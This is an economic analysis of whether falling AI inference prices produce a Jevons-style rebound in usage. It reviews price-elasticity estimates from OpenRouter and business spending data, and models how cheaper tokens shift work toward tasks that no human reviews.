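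The resource must also make up a large share of the cost of the service. Sorrell calculated that doubling energy efficiency cuts the total cost by 25 per cent if energy is half of it, but by only 5 per cent if energy is a tenth. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose the tokens for a draft contract cost $1 and a lawyer's check costs $50. An 80 per cent cut in token prices lowers the total from $51 to $50.20, which is unlikely to change how many contracts the firm drafts. If a company sorts its emails with a model and nobody checks the results, tokens are most of the running cost, and the same cut reduces it by nearly 80 per cent. Cheaper tokens therefore encourage the use of AI most in work that no human reviews.

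For businesses, much depends on how easily the cheaper resource can replace labour and equipment. Stern sets out a formula by the economist Harry Saunders for the short run, when the price of energy and the amounts of labour and equipment are fixed:

rebound = σ / (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of energy in total cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between energy and other inputs when their relative prices change. If energy is 10 per cent of costs and σ is 0.7, the rebound is 78 per cent. At that share, the rebound passes 100 per cent only if σ is above 0.9. If computing made up 40 per cent of a business's costs, the rebound would pass 100 per cent with a σ above 0.6. Some researchers put σ for energy between 0.6 and 1, while others have found averages near 0.3. For inference, σ must differ greatly between jobs, because a model can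 do all the work of labelling documents but cannot replace a doctor whose signature the law requires.

Saturation limits rebound. People stop turning up the heating when rooms reach about 21°C, and Sorrell expects rebound to shrink as homes get warmer. Demand for tokens seems far from such a limit, since a model can reason for longer, check its own work or try a problem ten times. But the number of tasks can stop growing while the number of tokens keeps rising. Once a company uses a model to sort every email it receives, cheaper tokens let it use more computing on each email but don't increase the number of emails that could be misfiled.

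Large responses also take time, because people need other equipment before they can use the cheaper service. Many British households could not afford to install gas pipes until the 1890s, when suppliers introduced coin-operated meters. Much of the equipment for inference already exists, and developers can often switch their software to a cheaper model quickly. Letting a model change customers' records takes longer, because the company has to connect it to the database, decide what it may do and retrain staff. Anyone who measures use a few weeks after a price cut will therefore miss part of the response.

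A shortage of chips can limit rebound. If demand for tokens grows faster than efficiency, AI companies need more chips, and the rise in chip rents in 2026 shows that chips can become scarce. Higher rents then offset part of the fall in inference prices.

Sorrell concluded that efficiency gains are most likely to increase total energy use when they come from a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, that businesses adopt early in its development. He thought this much less likely for insulation, which has only one use. Inference is closer to the steam engine, so a large rebound is plausible. However, we can't estimate the size of the rebound from this comparison, and Sorrell's evidence on steam engines is historical and has the same gap as Jevons's.

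### Counting uses instead of fuel

Energy economists measure rebound in terms of fuel, but the risk from AI depends on use, which can grow a great deal even when the rebound is low. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* and the rebound is *R*, use of the service grows by a factor of 1 + *R*(*g* − 1). Suppose cars become twice as efficient and the rebound is 30 per cent. Drivers burn 35 per cent less petrol, but they drive 30 per cent further, which gives them more opportunities to crash. With a tenfold improvement and the same rebound, they would drive 3.7 times as far. However, a rebound measured for small improvements may not hold for such a large one. If the elasticity of distance driven with respect to efficiency stayed at 0.3 instead, they would drive twice as far.

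Most indirect rebound does not carry over either. A company that saves money on tokens and spends it on business flights burns more fuel, but this gives its models no more chances to fail. The direct response to price is therefore a better guide to exposure than the economy-wide figures near 100 per cent. One of Jevons's indirect routes still applies, because a business that grows with the help of cheap inference may buy more of it and create work for other businesses that use it.

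AI prices have also fallen much faster than the price of light did. The price of light took two centuries to fall 3,000-fold, while the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell 1,000-fold in two years. Companies have had much less time to find uses for cheaper AI than British households had to find uses for better light, so some of their response to past price cuts has probably not happened yet.

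Finally, energy studies count units that are more or less alike. Researchers usually measure rebound in driving by distance, and Sorrell points out that this misses people who respond to cheaper travel by buying a heavier car. The problem is more serious for AI, because an elasticity measured in tokens does not distinguish more of the same work from work that the model does with new permissions.

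## How much more AI is used when it gets cheaper

Economists have begun to estimate the price elasticity of demand for language models, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers that publishes how many tokens each model processes. The more careful estimates run from about 0.7 to 2, but they measure how much more customers use one model, or one seller, when its price falls. Nobody has directly measured how much total AI use responds when prices fall generally. In the first few months, that response is probably smaller than these estimates, because many customers who take up a cheaper model were already using another one.

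### Diverted use and added use

When a model gets cheaper, some of its new work is diverted from other models. The rest is added use, work that no model would have done at the old price. Suppose customers use 1,000 million tokens a day, 100 million of them on model A. Its developer cuts the price by 10 per cent and use of A rises by 10 million tokens a day, so the price elasticity of demand for A is about one. If 8 million of those tokens came from rival models, total use rose by only 2 million.

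Now suppose that every developer cuts its price by 10 per cent. Customers have no new reason to switch, so each model gains only added use. At the same rate as for model A, that is 2 million tokens for every 100 million, or 2 per cent of the total. The elasticity of total use is then about 0.2. If the models are broadly alike,

elasticity of total use = elasticity for one model × share of its gain that is added use

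OpenAI needs the first elasticity to predict Luna's exposure, since Luna can fail on diverted work as easily as on added work. Anyone estimating how many accidents all models will cause together needs the second.

### Sellers of the same model

Several companies sell the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, often at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of price from that of quality, since a model should give much the same answers whoever runs it. They collected 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one seller processed with one model on one day, and fitted this equation:

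log(tokens) = β × log(price) + (effects of speed, delay and maximum prompt length) + (fixed effects) + error

Because tokens and price are both in logarithms, β is the elasticity with a minus sign in front. A fixed effect gives each day, model or seller its own average, so that the equation compares observations from the same day, model or seller. With fixed effects for days only, β was −0.55, an elasticity of 0.55. This version compares models of different quality, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides part of the response to price. Adding a fixed effect for each model raised the elasticity to 1.08. In the strictest version, each model had its own average on each day and each seller had its own average for each model. The elasticity was then 1.11, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

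Demirer and colleagues concluded that an elasticity only just above one is evidence against the Jevons paradox. Customers can buy the identical model from another company, so most of what a cheaper seller gains should be use diverted from other sellers. If the elasticity is only just above one when switching is this easy, the elasticity of total use must be well below one. They limited this conclusion to the short run. Companies take time to decide whether to use a model and for what, so a price change that lasts a few days may hardly affect their plans, while several years of falling prices could change them a great deal.

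The short-run argument is sound, and OpenRouter's automatic routing strengthens it. Customers can let OpenRouter's software choose the seller, and the software takes price into account, so part of the measured response to price comes from an algorithm rather than from anyone deciding to use more AI.

An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for identical goods. If customers compared prices closely, a seller that undercut its rivals by 10 per cent would see its usage rise by far more than 11 per cent. Many customers evidently stay with a seller for its reliability or out of habit, at least for a while. The estimate may therefore capture only the first part of the response, and the response over a year could be larger.

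Demirer and colleagues also tested more directly whether new models take use from existing ones, by tracking use of the most popular models for 20 days before and after a new one appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but less capable than the best models, total use rose along with use of the new model, and other models lost little. Another fast, cheap model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, was the only major release after which total use jumped unusually far above its trend. Cheap models may therefore add more use than expensive upgrades do. But a large new customer could have arrived in the same weeks as either cheap model, and a before-and-after comparison would count that customer's tokens as an effect of the launch.

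### Comparisons between models

Comparing models with different prices reveals little about how much more customers would use the same model if it became cheaper, because the models also differ in quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that across models, a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. The study did not present this as cause and effect. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, but customers used it about 9,000 times as much because it was better.

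Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tried to remove this problem by comparing models with equal scores on a combination of many benchmarks, adjusting for speed, maximum prompt length and developer. After these adjustments, a 1 per cent lower price was associated with about 0.7 per cent more use. Expensive models may still have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, in which case the true elasticity is higher.

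To check this figure, Zhang and colleagues measured how use responded when developers of closed models changed their list prices. They found an elasticity of 0.87, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.36 to 1.49. This estimate depends on an adjustment for delay, because customers need time to test a different model and connect it to their software. In a separate calculation, they estimated that customers complete about 12 per cent of the remaining adjustment each week. At that rate, 23 per cent of the eventual response appears within one week of a price change and 81 per cent within twelve weeks, so a study that stopped after two weeks would miss most of the effect.

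Zhang and colleagues got higher elasticities, from 1.4 to 1.9, when they used sellers' profit margins. The less sensitive customers are to price, the further above its costs a seller can charge. In the simplest version of the theory, the margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the elasticity. They used a typical margin of 73 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. The estimate rises to 1.9 if a developer also considers the customers it would draw from its own other models. A related calculation, based on how steeply prices rise with a model's ability, gives 1.6 to 2.1.

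The elasticity estimate based on profit margins is weak. Zhang and colleagues could not observe the margins of closed models, so they estimated margins for open-weight models by comparing the developer's price with the lowest price any company charged for the same model. A quarter of those margins were below 20 per cent, and a margin of 20 per cent would imply an elasticity of five. The theory also assumes that sellers set prices to maximise profit, but a company in a price war may accept a low margin to win customers.

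Lisk (2026), a student at New York University, estimated an elasticity of 0.78 in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*. The prices of individual models had hardly moved between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups, whose average prices did change. These averages also fall when customers move to cheaper models, so Lisk applied a statistical correction based on the number and quality of competing products. This correction works only if competition affects use through price and through a product's standing among similar models, and in no other way.

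Lisk also had to assume how large the market was, including people who might have used OpenRouter but did not. The elasticity of 0.78 is based on a market twice the size of OpenRouter's actual use. With a market 1.5 times that size, the elasticity is 1.10.

Lisk's equation implies a much smaller response for total use. If every price on OpenRouter fell by 1 per cent, use of each group would rise by 0.21 per cent relative to the part of the market outside OpenRouter. Lisk assumed that this outside part made up half of the market in every week, so total use on OpenRouter would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. This result deserves little weight, because the assumption made it impossible to detect growth in the market. Zhang and colleagues' work has the same limitation, because they analysed each model's share of OpenRouter's tokens and not growth in the total.

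| Comparison | Elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, ignoring quality | 0.05 to 0.07 | *State of AI* |
| Different models of equal measured ability | 0.69 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Groups of models from one developer | 0.78, or 1.10 with a smaller assumed market | Lisk |
| The same closed model before and after a price change | 0.87 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Different sellers of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues |
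| Inferred from profit margins | 1.4 to 1.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Inferred from how steeply prices rise with ability | 1.6 to 2.1 | Zhang and colleagues |

All of these estimates describe OpenRouter's customers, who can change models by editing one line of their software. A bank that has spent months approving a model will switch more slowly, so the estimates probably overstate how much use a price cut shifts between models in the rest of the market. They are weaker evidence about added use, because customers who can switch easily may or may not have more work to give a model.

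### A discount on two new models

The price cuts of summer 2026 came close to a natural experiment because prices fell for two models, Terra and Luna, but not for a similar one, Sol, which can serve as the control. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 50 per cent discount on Terra and Luna for customers who bought them through OpenRouter between 27 July and 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, which brought the combined discount to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna.

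OpenRouter compared average daily use during the discount with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. For Terra, use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level while the price fell to 0.4 times, so the elasticity is log(5.6) / log(1/0.4), or 1.9.

| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, compared with before | 0.4 times | 0.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Daily tokens, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times | 1.11 times |
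| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 | – |
| Implied spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

These figures are calculated as if the full discount had applied from the first day. Allowing for the three days at 50 per cent raises Luna's elasticity to 1.2 and leaves Terra's about the same. Dividing by Sol's growth, to remove changes common to all three models, lowers both elasticities slightly. Either way, customers spent more on Terra and Luna after the price fell, which is consistent with the Jevons paradox. Sol's use also jumped as soon as OpenRouter began a 50 per cent discount on it on 17 August, which supports the idea that price mattered.

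The figures still greatly overstate the effect of price on total use, partly because all three models had gone on sale only on 9 July. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier model's share of the work in a typical application peaks about four weeks after it arrives. Customers were therefore still trying the models out during the comparison period, and use would have been nearing its peak during the discount anyway. Sol's small increase suggests that the models' newness had a modest effect, but developers may test a flagship model on the first day and take longer to move routine work to a cheap one.

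Terra and Luna also started from a very small share, rising together from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. OpenRouter concluded that about three quarters of this gain came from competitors, because other developers' models lost 5.3 points while OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. But because shares always add up to 100 per cent, every other model's share would have fallen even if customers had kept all their existing work where it was and given Terra and Luna only new tasks. Most developers' token volumes rose during the discount, though Anthropic's did not.

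To tell diverted use from added use, we need to know how fast OpenRouter's total was growing. OpenRouter did not publish that figure with its analysis, but we can estimate it from its other numbers. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, a 1.75-fold increase, so the total grew by no more than about 15 per cent. Terra and Luna's extra tokens equalled about 8 per cent of the earlier total, which leaves growth of about 6 per cent for all the other models.

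How much of Terra and Luna's gain came from other models depends on how fast those models would have grown without the discount. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in half a year, or about 12 per cent growth every 19 days, the time between the midpoints of the two periods. If the other models would have grown by 12 per cent and grew by only 6, they lost work equal to about 70 per cent of what Terra and Luna gained. The other 30 per cent would then be added use, and multiplying that share by the measured elasticities gives a response of total use between 0.3 and 0.6. This result is fragile, because the share diverted from other models rises from zero to 100 per cent as the assumed underlying growth rises from 6 to 15 per cent.

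Even the 30 per cent may not have been new use. The extra discount was available only through OpenRouter, so customers who normally bought Luna from OpenAI or Amazon had a good reason to switch to OpenRouter for three weeks. Their requests would appear in OpenRouter's data as new use, although the customer, the model and the task had not changed.

The best reason for caution is that use rose after the discount ended. On 15 August the prices of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter doubled, back to OpenAI's new list prices. Average daily use over the next six days was 1.38 times what it had been during the discount, so price was not the only influence. OpenRouter said in a post on X that the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount, only about 32 per cent used them at all in those six days,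 and 18 per cent used them at least as much as before.

If a few accounts can offset the effect of doubling the price, a few accounts could also have produced much of the original 14-fold increase. Six days is also too short to tell whether customers would keep using the models, especially since the last day's data may be incomplete and Sol had become cheaper in the meantime. The experiment does show that use of a single model can multiply within three weeks of a price cut. This matters to a developer planning for the model's exposure, whether the tokens came from new work or from a rival.

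### What businesses do with their budgets

Data on company spending avoid some of these problems because they cover purchases from more than one seller, so a company's total does not change if it moves its work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reported that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Some businesses had not planned for the increase. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, questioned whether the spending had produced better features for customers. Among the biggest spenders, costs jumped by half or more in about one month out of four.

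Spending then levelled off as prices fell. It was still rising in July 2026, according to Kharazian in *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. In October he told Phillips that businesses had used more tokens in both August and September but spent the same amount on them. By late November, he said, the companies that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

When spending stays flat as the price falls, the measured elasticity is one. This is the nearest thing to an estimate of how total use responds to price, at least for American businesses that buy from OpenAI and Anthropic. But new models and wider use of agents would have raised the number of tokens even at constant prices, which suggests that the elasticity for price alone was below one. Budget cuts and summer holidays had the opposite effect, reducing token use and so lowering the measured elasticity.

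The slowdown may partly disappear as more data arrive. Ramp first reported that the top 1 per cent of businesses spent $7,205 per employee in August, 9.7 per cent less than the $7,976 they spent in July. But the July figure was originally about $7,400 and rose by 8 per cent when late transactions came in. If the August figure rises by the same percentage, the drop will shrink to less than 3 per cent.

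Budget limits would help explain an elasticity near one. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that budgets for AI use had become normal, although they thought reports of runaway spending at companies such as Meta and Uber were overstated. A team that always spends its full budget of $10,000 a month buys 10 billion tokens at $1 per million and 20 billion at 50 cents, so its elasticity is exactly one. The budget caps the team's spending but not its use of AI, which the finance department may not realize. When the price halves, the team's exposure to risk can double without anyone approving an increase.

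Other companies save money by changing models. At one large software company described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the internal coding tool starts with the cheaper Claude Sonnet, and developers who prefer Opus have to select it every time. Ramp also found that companies were setting cheaper models as the default. When a company switches to a cheaper model, its average price falls because of its own choice, so the lower price did not cause any change in its use. If it keeps doing the same work, its price and spending fall while its use stays the same. Ramp's totals combine such companies with those that bought more because OpenAI or Anthropic had cut a price.

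### Growth that price cannot explain

According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter processed 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. They estimate that the price of a token from a model of fixed quality fell by 71 per cent a year, or about 27-fold over the period. People often cite the growth of AI use as prices fell as proof of the Jevons paradox, but if price had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be 2.9, higher than any estimate from more careful comparisons.

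OpenRouter's own success explains some of the growth, since new customers may have switched from other services. But it cannot explain all of the growth, because Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's volume had grown no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products. Google's total is a poor measure of how price affects use, however, since it includes products that people use for free.

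Better models account for more of the growth than lower prices do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large improvement in ability (one standard deviation across the models they studied) multiplies a model's share by about 15. At an elasticity of 0.69, a model's price would have to fall to about one-fiftieth to produce the same gain. Part of the gain from greater ability is use diverted from weaker models, and price cuts divert use too. But better models also make new work possible, since someone who needs a working program has no use for a model that can't write one, however cheap it is.

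Better quality and lower prices are hard to tell apart in practice. If last year's best model could fix a software bug for $10 and this year's cheap model can do it for $1, a customer may see this as a cheaper repair or as a more capable cheap model. Anyone forecasting total use doesn't need to separate the two. But the distinction matters when a company cuts the price of an existing model, as OpenAI did with Luna. The model's ability stays the same, so a forecast based on past growth, which reflects both better models and lower prices, would be much too high.

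Agents can increase the number of tokens used faster than the number of actions a model takes. Among coding agents on OpenRouter, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. If their total tokens had risen tenfold in that time, the number of requests would have risen only about 3.5-fold. Zhang and colleagues tested whether lower prices lead customers to send longer requests, but different methods gave conflicting results. Requests also grew longer because customers gave the more capable models more complicated work. An elasticity measured in tokens may therefore overstate the growth in separate actions, each of which could go wrong.

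### The likely response of total use

For about the first three months after a general price cut, a reasonable range for the elasticity of total use is 0.2 to 0.8. Estimates for single models and sellers cluster between 0.7 and 1.1, but some of the use they count is diverted from other models or sellers. The rough calculation from OpenRouter's discount gives 0.3 to 0.6. Values close to zero are unlikely, because companies with fixed budgets buy more tokens as soon as the price falls. For the elasticity to exceed one, nearly all of the response would have to be new work, and customers would have to find that work within weeks.

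Over a year or more, an elasticity of 0.7 to 1.5 is more plausible, because customers have time to build products around a cheaper model. Ramp's figures are consistent with an elasticity near one even over a few months. Hull and Sattath collected estimates for cloud computing of 0.5 to 1.2, which overlap with the lower part of this range. Estimates for nineteenth-century lighting overlap with the upper part.

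Some direct evidence supports the short-run range, although most of it comes from one marketplace with unusually flexible customers. The long-run range is a judgement, because no researcher has observed how buyers respond over several years to a price change unrelated to better models. Possibly none ever will, since price changes and better models usually come together. A seller could narrow the short-run range by offering discounts to randomly chosen companies and tracking their purchases from all suppliers for six months. A company like Ramp, which records what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, could help with the tracking.

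If all prices halved, the short-run range implies that people would use 15 to 75 per cent more AI within a few months. The long-run range implies that they would use 1.6 to 2.8 times as much as before. When a single model becomes cheaper and its rivals do not, use of that model can grow far more, and within weeks, according to OpenRouter's figures.

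## How cheap inference brings in new uses and removes human review

Token counts show that people use AI more when it gets cheaper, but they don't show whether the extra tokens went to new kinds of work or whether anyone checked the results. Both depend on how companies choose tasks for a model. Cheaper tokens matter most for small tasks done in very large numbers, which are often worth doing only if nobody checks the results.

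### When a task is worth giving to a model

A company gains by giving a task to a model if

value of the result > tokens × price + integration + review + expected cost of errors

Integration is the cost of connecting the model to the company's software, divided by the number of tasks. Review is what the company pays people to check the output. The expected cost of errors is the probability of an uncaught mistake multiplied by what that mistake would cost the company.

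Suppose token prices fall tenfold, as they did between Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. One company uses a model to translate the safety manual for a machine, and a professional translator checks the result. Another company records a million customer calls a month and wants to know which ones mention a faulty product. Checking each call with a model takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, which cost 1 cent at Haiku 4.5's prices and a tenth of a cent at Haiku 5.5's. All figures except the prices are hypothetical.

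| | Manual, before | Manual, after | One call, before | One call, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $900 | $900 | 0.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| Tokens | $3 | $0.30 | 1.0¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Integration | $10 | $10 | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Review | $300 | $300 | none | none |
| Expected cost of errors | $40 | $40 | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Gain or loss | $547 | $549.70 | −0.7¢ | 0.2¢ |

The price cut raises the gain on the manual by half of one per cent, too little to be a reason to translate more manuals. It turns a monthly loss of $7,000 on the calls into a gain of $2,000, but only if employees review very few of them. At $30 an hour, an employee who spent a minute on each call would cost 50 cents per call, a hundred times what the model's answer is worth. Even a five-second check would cost about 4 cents. The company can afford to check one call in a thousand, for about $500 a month. It would then learn roughly how often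 the model is wrong, but nearly all the individual mistakes would remain.

Review is worth paying for if it costs less than the errors it prevents, so cheaper tokens alone don't give a company a reason to stop checking work. Suppose the expected cost of errors in the manual is $600 without the translator's check and $40 with it. The check saves $560 and costs $300, whether the tokens cost $3 or 30 cents. In this simple model, the unreviewed share of work grows because cheaper tokens bring in new work that nobody would have reviewed at any token price.

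The formula counts only the errors that the company pays for. If the model overlooks a call about an overheating battery, the customer may suffer much of the damage, so a task can be profitable for the company and still do more harm than good.

### Cheap models and the spread of tasks

If companies choose in this way, we would expect them to use cheap, weaker models for some work and expensive ones for the rest. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern on OpenRouter in November and early December 2025. They rated models on a benchmark index, where the best scored just over 0.7. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

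Prices varied more than ability did. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to appear higher in search results), but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. These prices are a poor guide to how much a mistake would matter, since a wrong answer about the law can do more damage than a badly ranked web page. The legal category is loose, however. In *State of AI*, 43 per cent of the category's tokens came under a general government heading, and the software that sorted the requests read at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

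*State of AI* also compared the price of each type of work with its volume. The two largest types were programming and roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters. Both cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. Finance, health and marketing had low volumes and higher prices. One label can cover tasks with very different risks. Within health, for example, people asked about medical research, counselling, treatment and diagnosis, and no topic made up more than a quarter of the tokens.

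According to the same study, making some models very cheap led people to use them for far more tasks. That may be true, but the study compared different models and did not track how customers' use of a model changed when its price did.

Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells access to models, show more directly where new volume goes. In July 2026 its customers used 59 per cent more tokens than in June, and the average price they paid fell by 13.6 per cent, almost entirely because they used a cheaper mix of models. Of the volume that OpenAI's models gained, 85 per cent went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest in the GPT-5 family. Some of this volume was existing work moved to a different model, since three quarters of the larger customers moved at least a tenth of their use between models. But moving existing work to cheaper models would not by itself raise token use by 59 per cent.

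New model launches also fit the formula, though imperfectly. An upgrade at an unchanged price mostly improves work that customers already give to a model, while a cheap model makes additional tasks worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet took most of its early use from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as 3.7 had from 3.5. On Microsoft's cloud service, the share of companies using the two most popular older models fell as soon as GPT-4o arrived. By contrast, Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash took little visible use from other models, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of its time, caused no sudden drop in the use of its rivals either.

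The rapid growth of Grok Code Fast 1 is especially uncertain evidence of the effect of a price cut. xAI subsidised the model's launch, and it was free in Roo Code, a popular open-source programming app. Developers may use a free coding model more than they would use one with even a low price.

### Free access and self-hosting

Giving a model away can change who uses it. *State of AI* found that programming made up more than 80 per cent of the use of xAI's models for much of 2025. In late November, some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, and within a few weeks the shares for technology questions, roleplay and academic work had risen noticeably. The study attributed the change to an influx of people who weren't developers.

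People on a free tier spend only their time, so they will try a model on almost anything, up to limits that the provider sets partly according to the cost of inference. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) separates apparent human requests from those of agents. In October, a typical human conversation had six turns, with about 3,500 tokens per request, or roughly 21,000 tokens in all. At the average price that human users paid in early January, $0.82 per million tokens, $1 million would pay for about 58 million of these conversations. At November's price of $0.41, it would pay for about 116 million. If the provider spent the saving on a better model instead, the number of conversations might not change.

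Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that the value American consumers got from generative AI, beyond what they paid for it, rose from $112 billion a year in early 2025 to $172 billion a year by early 2026. Most of the tools were free or nearly free, so lower consumer prices can explain little of this growth. Better models, higher usage limits and greater familiarity are more likely causes.

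Organisations that run open-weight models on their own hardware can use its idle hours for tasks worth a fraction of a cent. *State of AI* found that small open-weight models were losing share on OpenRouter, but noted that people most often run these models on their own machines. Their total use may therefore have grown without any marketplace recording it. People also choose open-weight models for reasons other than cost. Roleplay made up about 52 per cent of open-weight use on OpenRouter, and the study suggested that users valued the looser content restrictions. Self-hosting therefore adds some uses that the providers of closed models try to prevent.

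### Why agents use so many tokens

Agents have changed the cost of a task more than chat has. OpenRouter classifies its customers' API keys, the credentials that programs use to send requests, as human, agentic or mixed. It uses seven signals, including how often a key's requests call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Agentic keys sent 19 per cent of all tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. They made only 21 per cent of the requests, but the average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human one.

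Most of those tokens are repeats, because an agent's software resends the task history at every step. If the first request contains *c* tokens and each step adds *a* more, a job with *n* steps uses this many input tokens:

*n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If a job starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more, a job of 10 steps uses 145,000 input tokens and a job of 100 steps uses about 6 million, which is 41 times as many.

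Caching keeps this repetition affordable. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), cached input rose from about 60 per cent of agentic tokens in January to just under 90 per cent in September. At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, a million tokens from a typical agent cost about $0.51 with caching and would cost $2.08 without it. Chat users save less because they keep asking new questions and want longer answers. Output made up about 12 per cent of their tokens, compared with about 1 per cent for agents.

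Prices have therefore fallen much faster for agents than for people. In early January 2026, the average price per million tokens was $1.00 for agentic keys and $0.82 for human keys. By the second week of November, it had fallen 88 per cent to $0.12 for agentic keys and 50 per cent to $0.41 for human keys. Caching caused only part of this difference, since many agents also moved to cheap open-weight models. Prices fell most for the work with the most steps and the least human involvement in each.

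### When people stop checking

The average agentic conversation in October had 112 turns. If each turn was a request of average length, a rough estimate for the whole job is 9.7 million tokens. Those tokens would have cost $9.70 at January's price and $1.16 at November's. If an employee who earns $60 an hour then spends 15 minutes checking the result, the check costs $15, which is 61 per cent of the total at January's price and 93 per cent at November's. At November's price, a manager who wants to cut the cost further could save $15 by dropping the review, but at most $1.16 by finding cheaper tokens.

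Whether dropping it makes sense depends on the model's error rate. Review is worth its cost if

error rate × share of errors that the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of review

If an error costs the company $500 and the employee catches 90 per cent of errors, the $15 check pays for itself as long as the model fails in more than 3.3 per cent of jobs. A better model may fail less often than that, and a company that considers only its own costs would then stop checking. Lower token prices cannot directly have this effect, because they aren't part of the calculation.

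Falling inference prices can remove human review indirectly, by making it cheap for a second model to do the checking. Suppose the first model fails in 5 per cent of jobs, and a second model can catch half of those errors. The table shows the average cost of checking one job, including the cost of errors that get through. The last row is calculated as if the employee and the model miss errors independently.

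| Who checks | Cost if a model's check costs $10 | Cost if it costs $1 | Jobs with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $25.00 | $25.00 | 5% |
| Employee | $17.50 | $17.50 | 0.5% |
| Second model | $22.50 | $13.50 | 2.5% |
| Both | $26.25 | $17.25 | 0.25% |

The company does best to rely on the employee if the model's check costs $10, but on the second model alone if it costs $1, even though five times as many errors then get through. Using both would cost slightly less than using the employee alone and let through half as many errors, but the company would give up a saving of $3.75 per job. A second model that caught 90 per cent of errors would be as good as the employee, so the outcome depends on how well models can find each other's mistakes.

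The formula also assumes that a company can buy more review whenever it needs it, but in practice its reviewers have a fixed number of hours. If they can check 160 jobs a week at 15 minutes each and cheaper tokens lead their colleagues to start 640, they must leave most of the jobs unchecked or spend less than four minutes on each, even if nobody has decided that review is no longer worthwhile.

Checking each step of an agent's work is harder still. A person who spent ten seconds approving each of 112 actions would need about 19 minutes, spread over the whole job. This helps explain why OpenAI used Luna to review its coding agent's actions.

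### How much AI work nobody supervises

Most published figures suggest that people still supervise the majority of AI use, although few measure supervision itself. Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, classifies a conversation as "augmentation" if the user works with the model and reviews its output, and as "automation" if the user hands the task over. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, 52 per cent of the conversations in a November 2025 sample were augmentation and 45 per cent were automation. Augmentation's share had risen since earlier samples, though falling prices might be expected to reduce it.

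The sample predates the price cuts of 2026 and the point when agents overtook people on OpenRouter. The two labels also describe how a conversation went, with little information about what happened to its output. Someone who hands a task to Claude in a chat window will usually read the answer. A business program that sends the same task through an API may pass the answer straight to another program, and PYMNTS noted that automation was more common in API use.

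Surveys of companies give lower figures for full autonomy. S&P Global found that 22 per cent of AI projects were ultimately meant to be fully autonomous. The consultancy Bain found that 7 per cent of companies ran fully autonomous agents in production, and that the most common arrangement, used by 38 per cent, involved human approval. But a survey counts a project that sorts a million calls a month the same as one that drafts ten reports. If 22 autonomous projects out of 100 each handled a million cases and the other 78 each handled a thousand, the autonomous projects would handle over 99 per cent of the cases.

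In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) and his Ramp colleague Ryan Stevens looked for unattended AI use in the timing of business activity. They reasoned that agents working around the clock would use as many tokens at weekends as on weekdays. Instead, Sunday's share of the tokens that businesses used fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 per cent share of company card transactions. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

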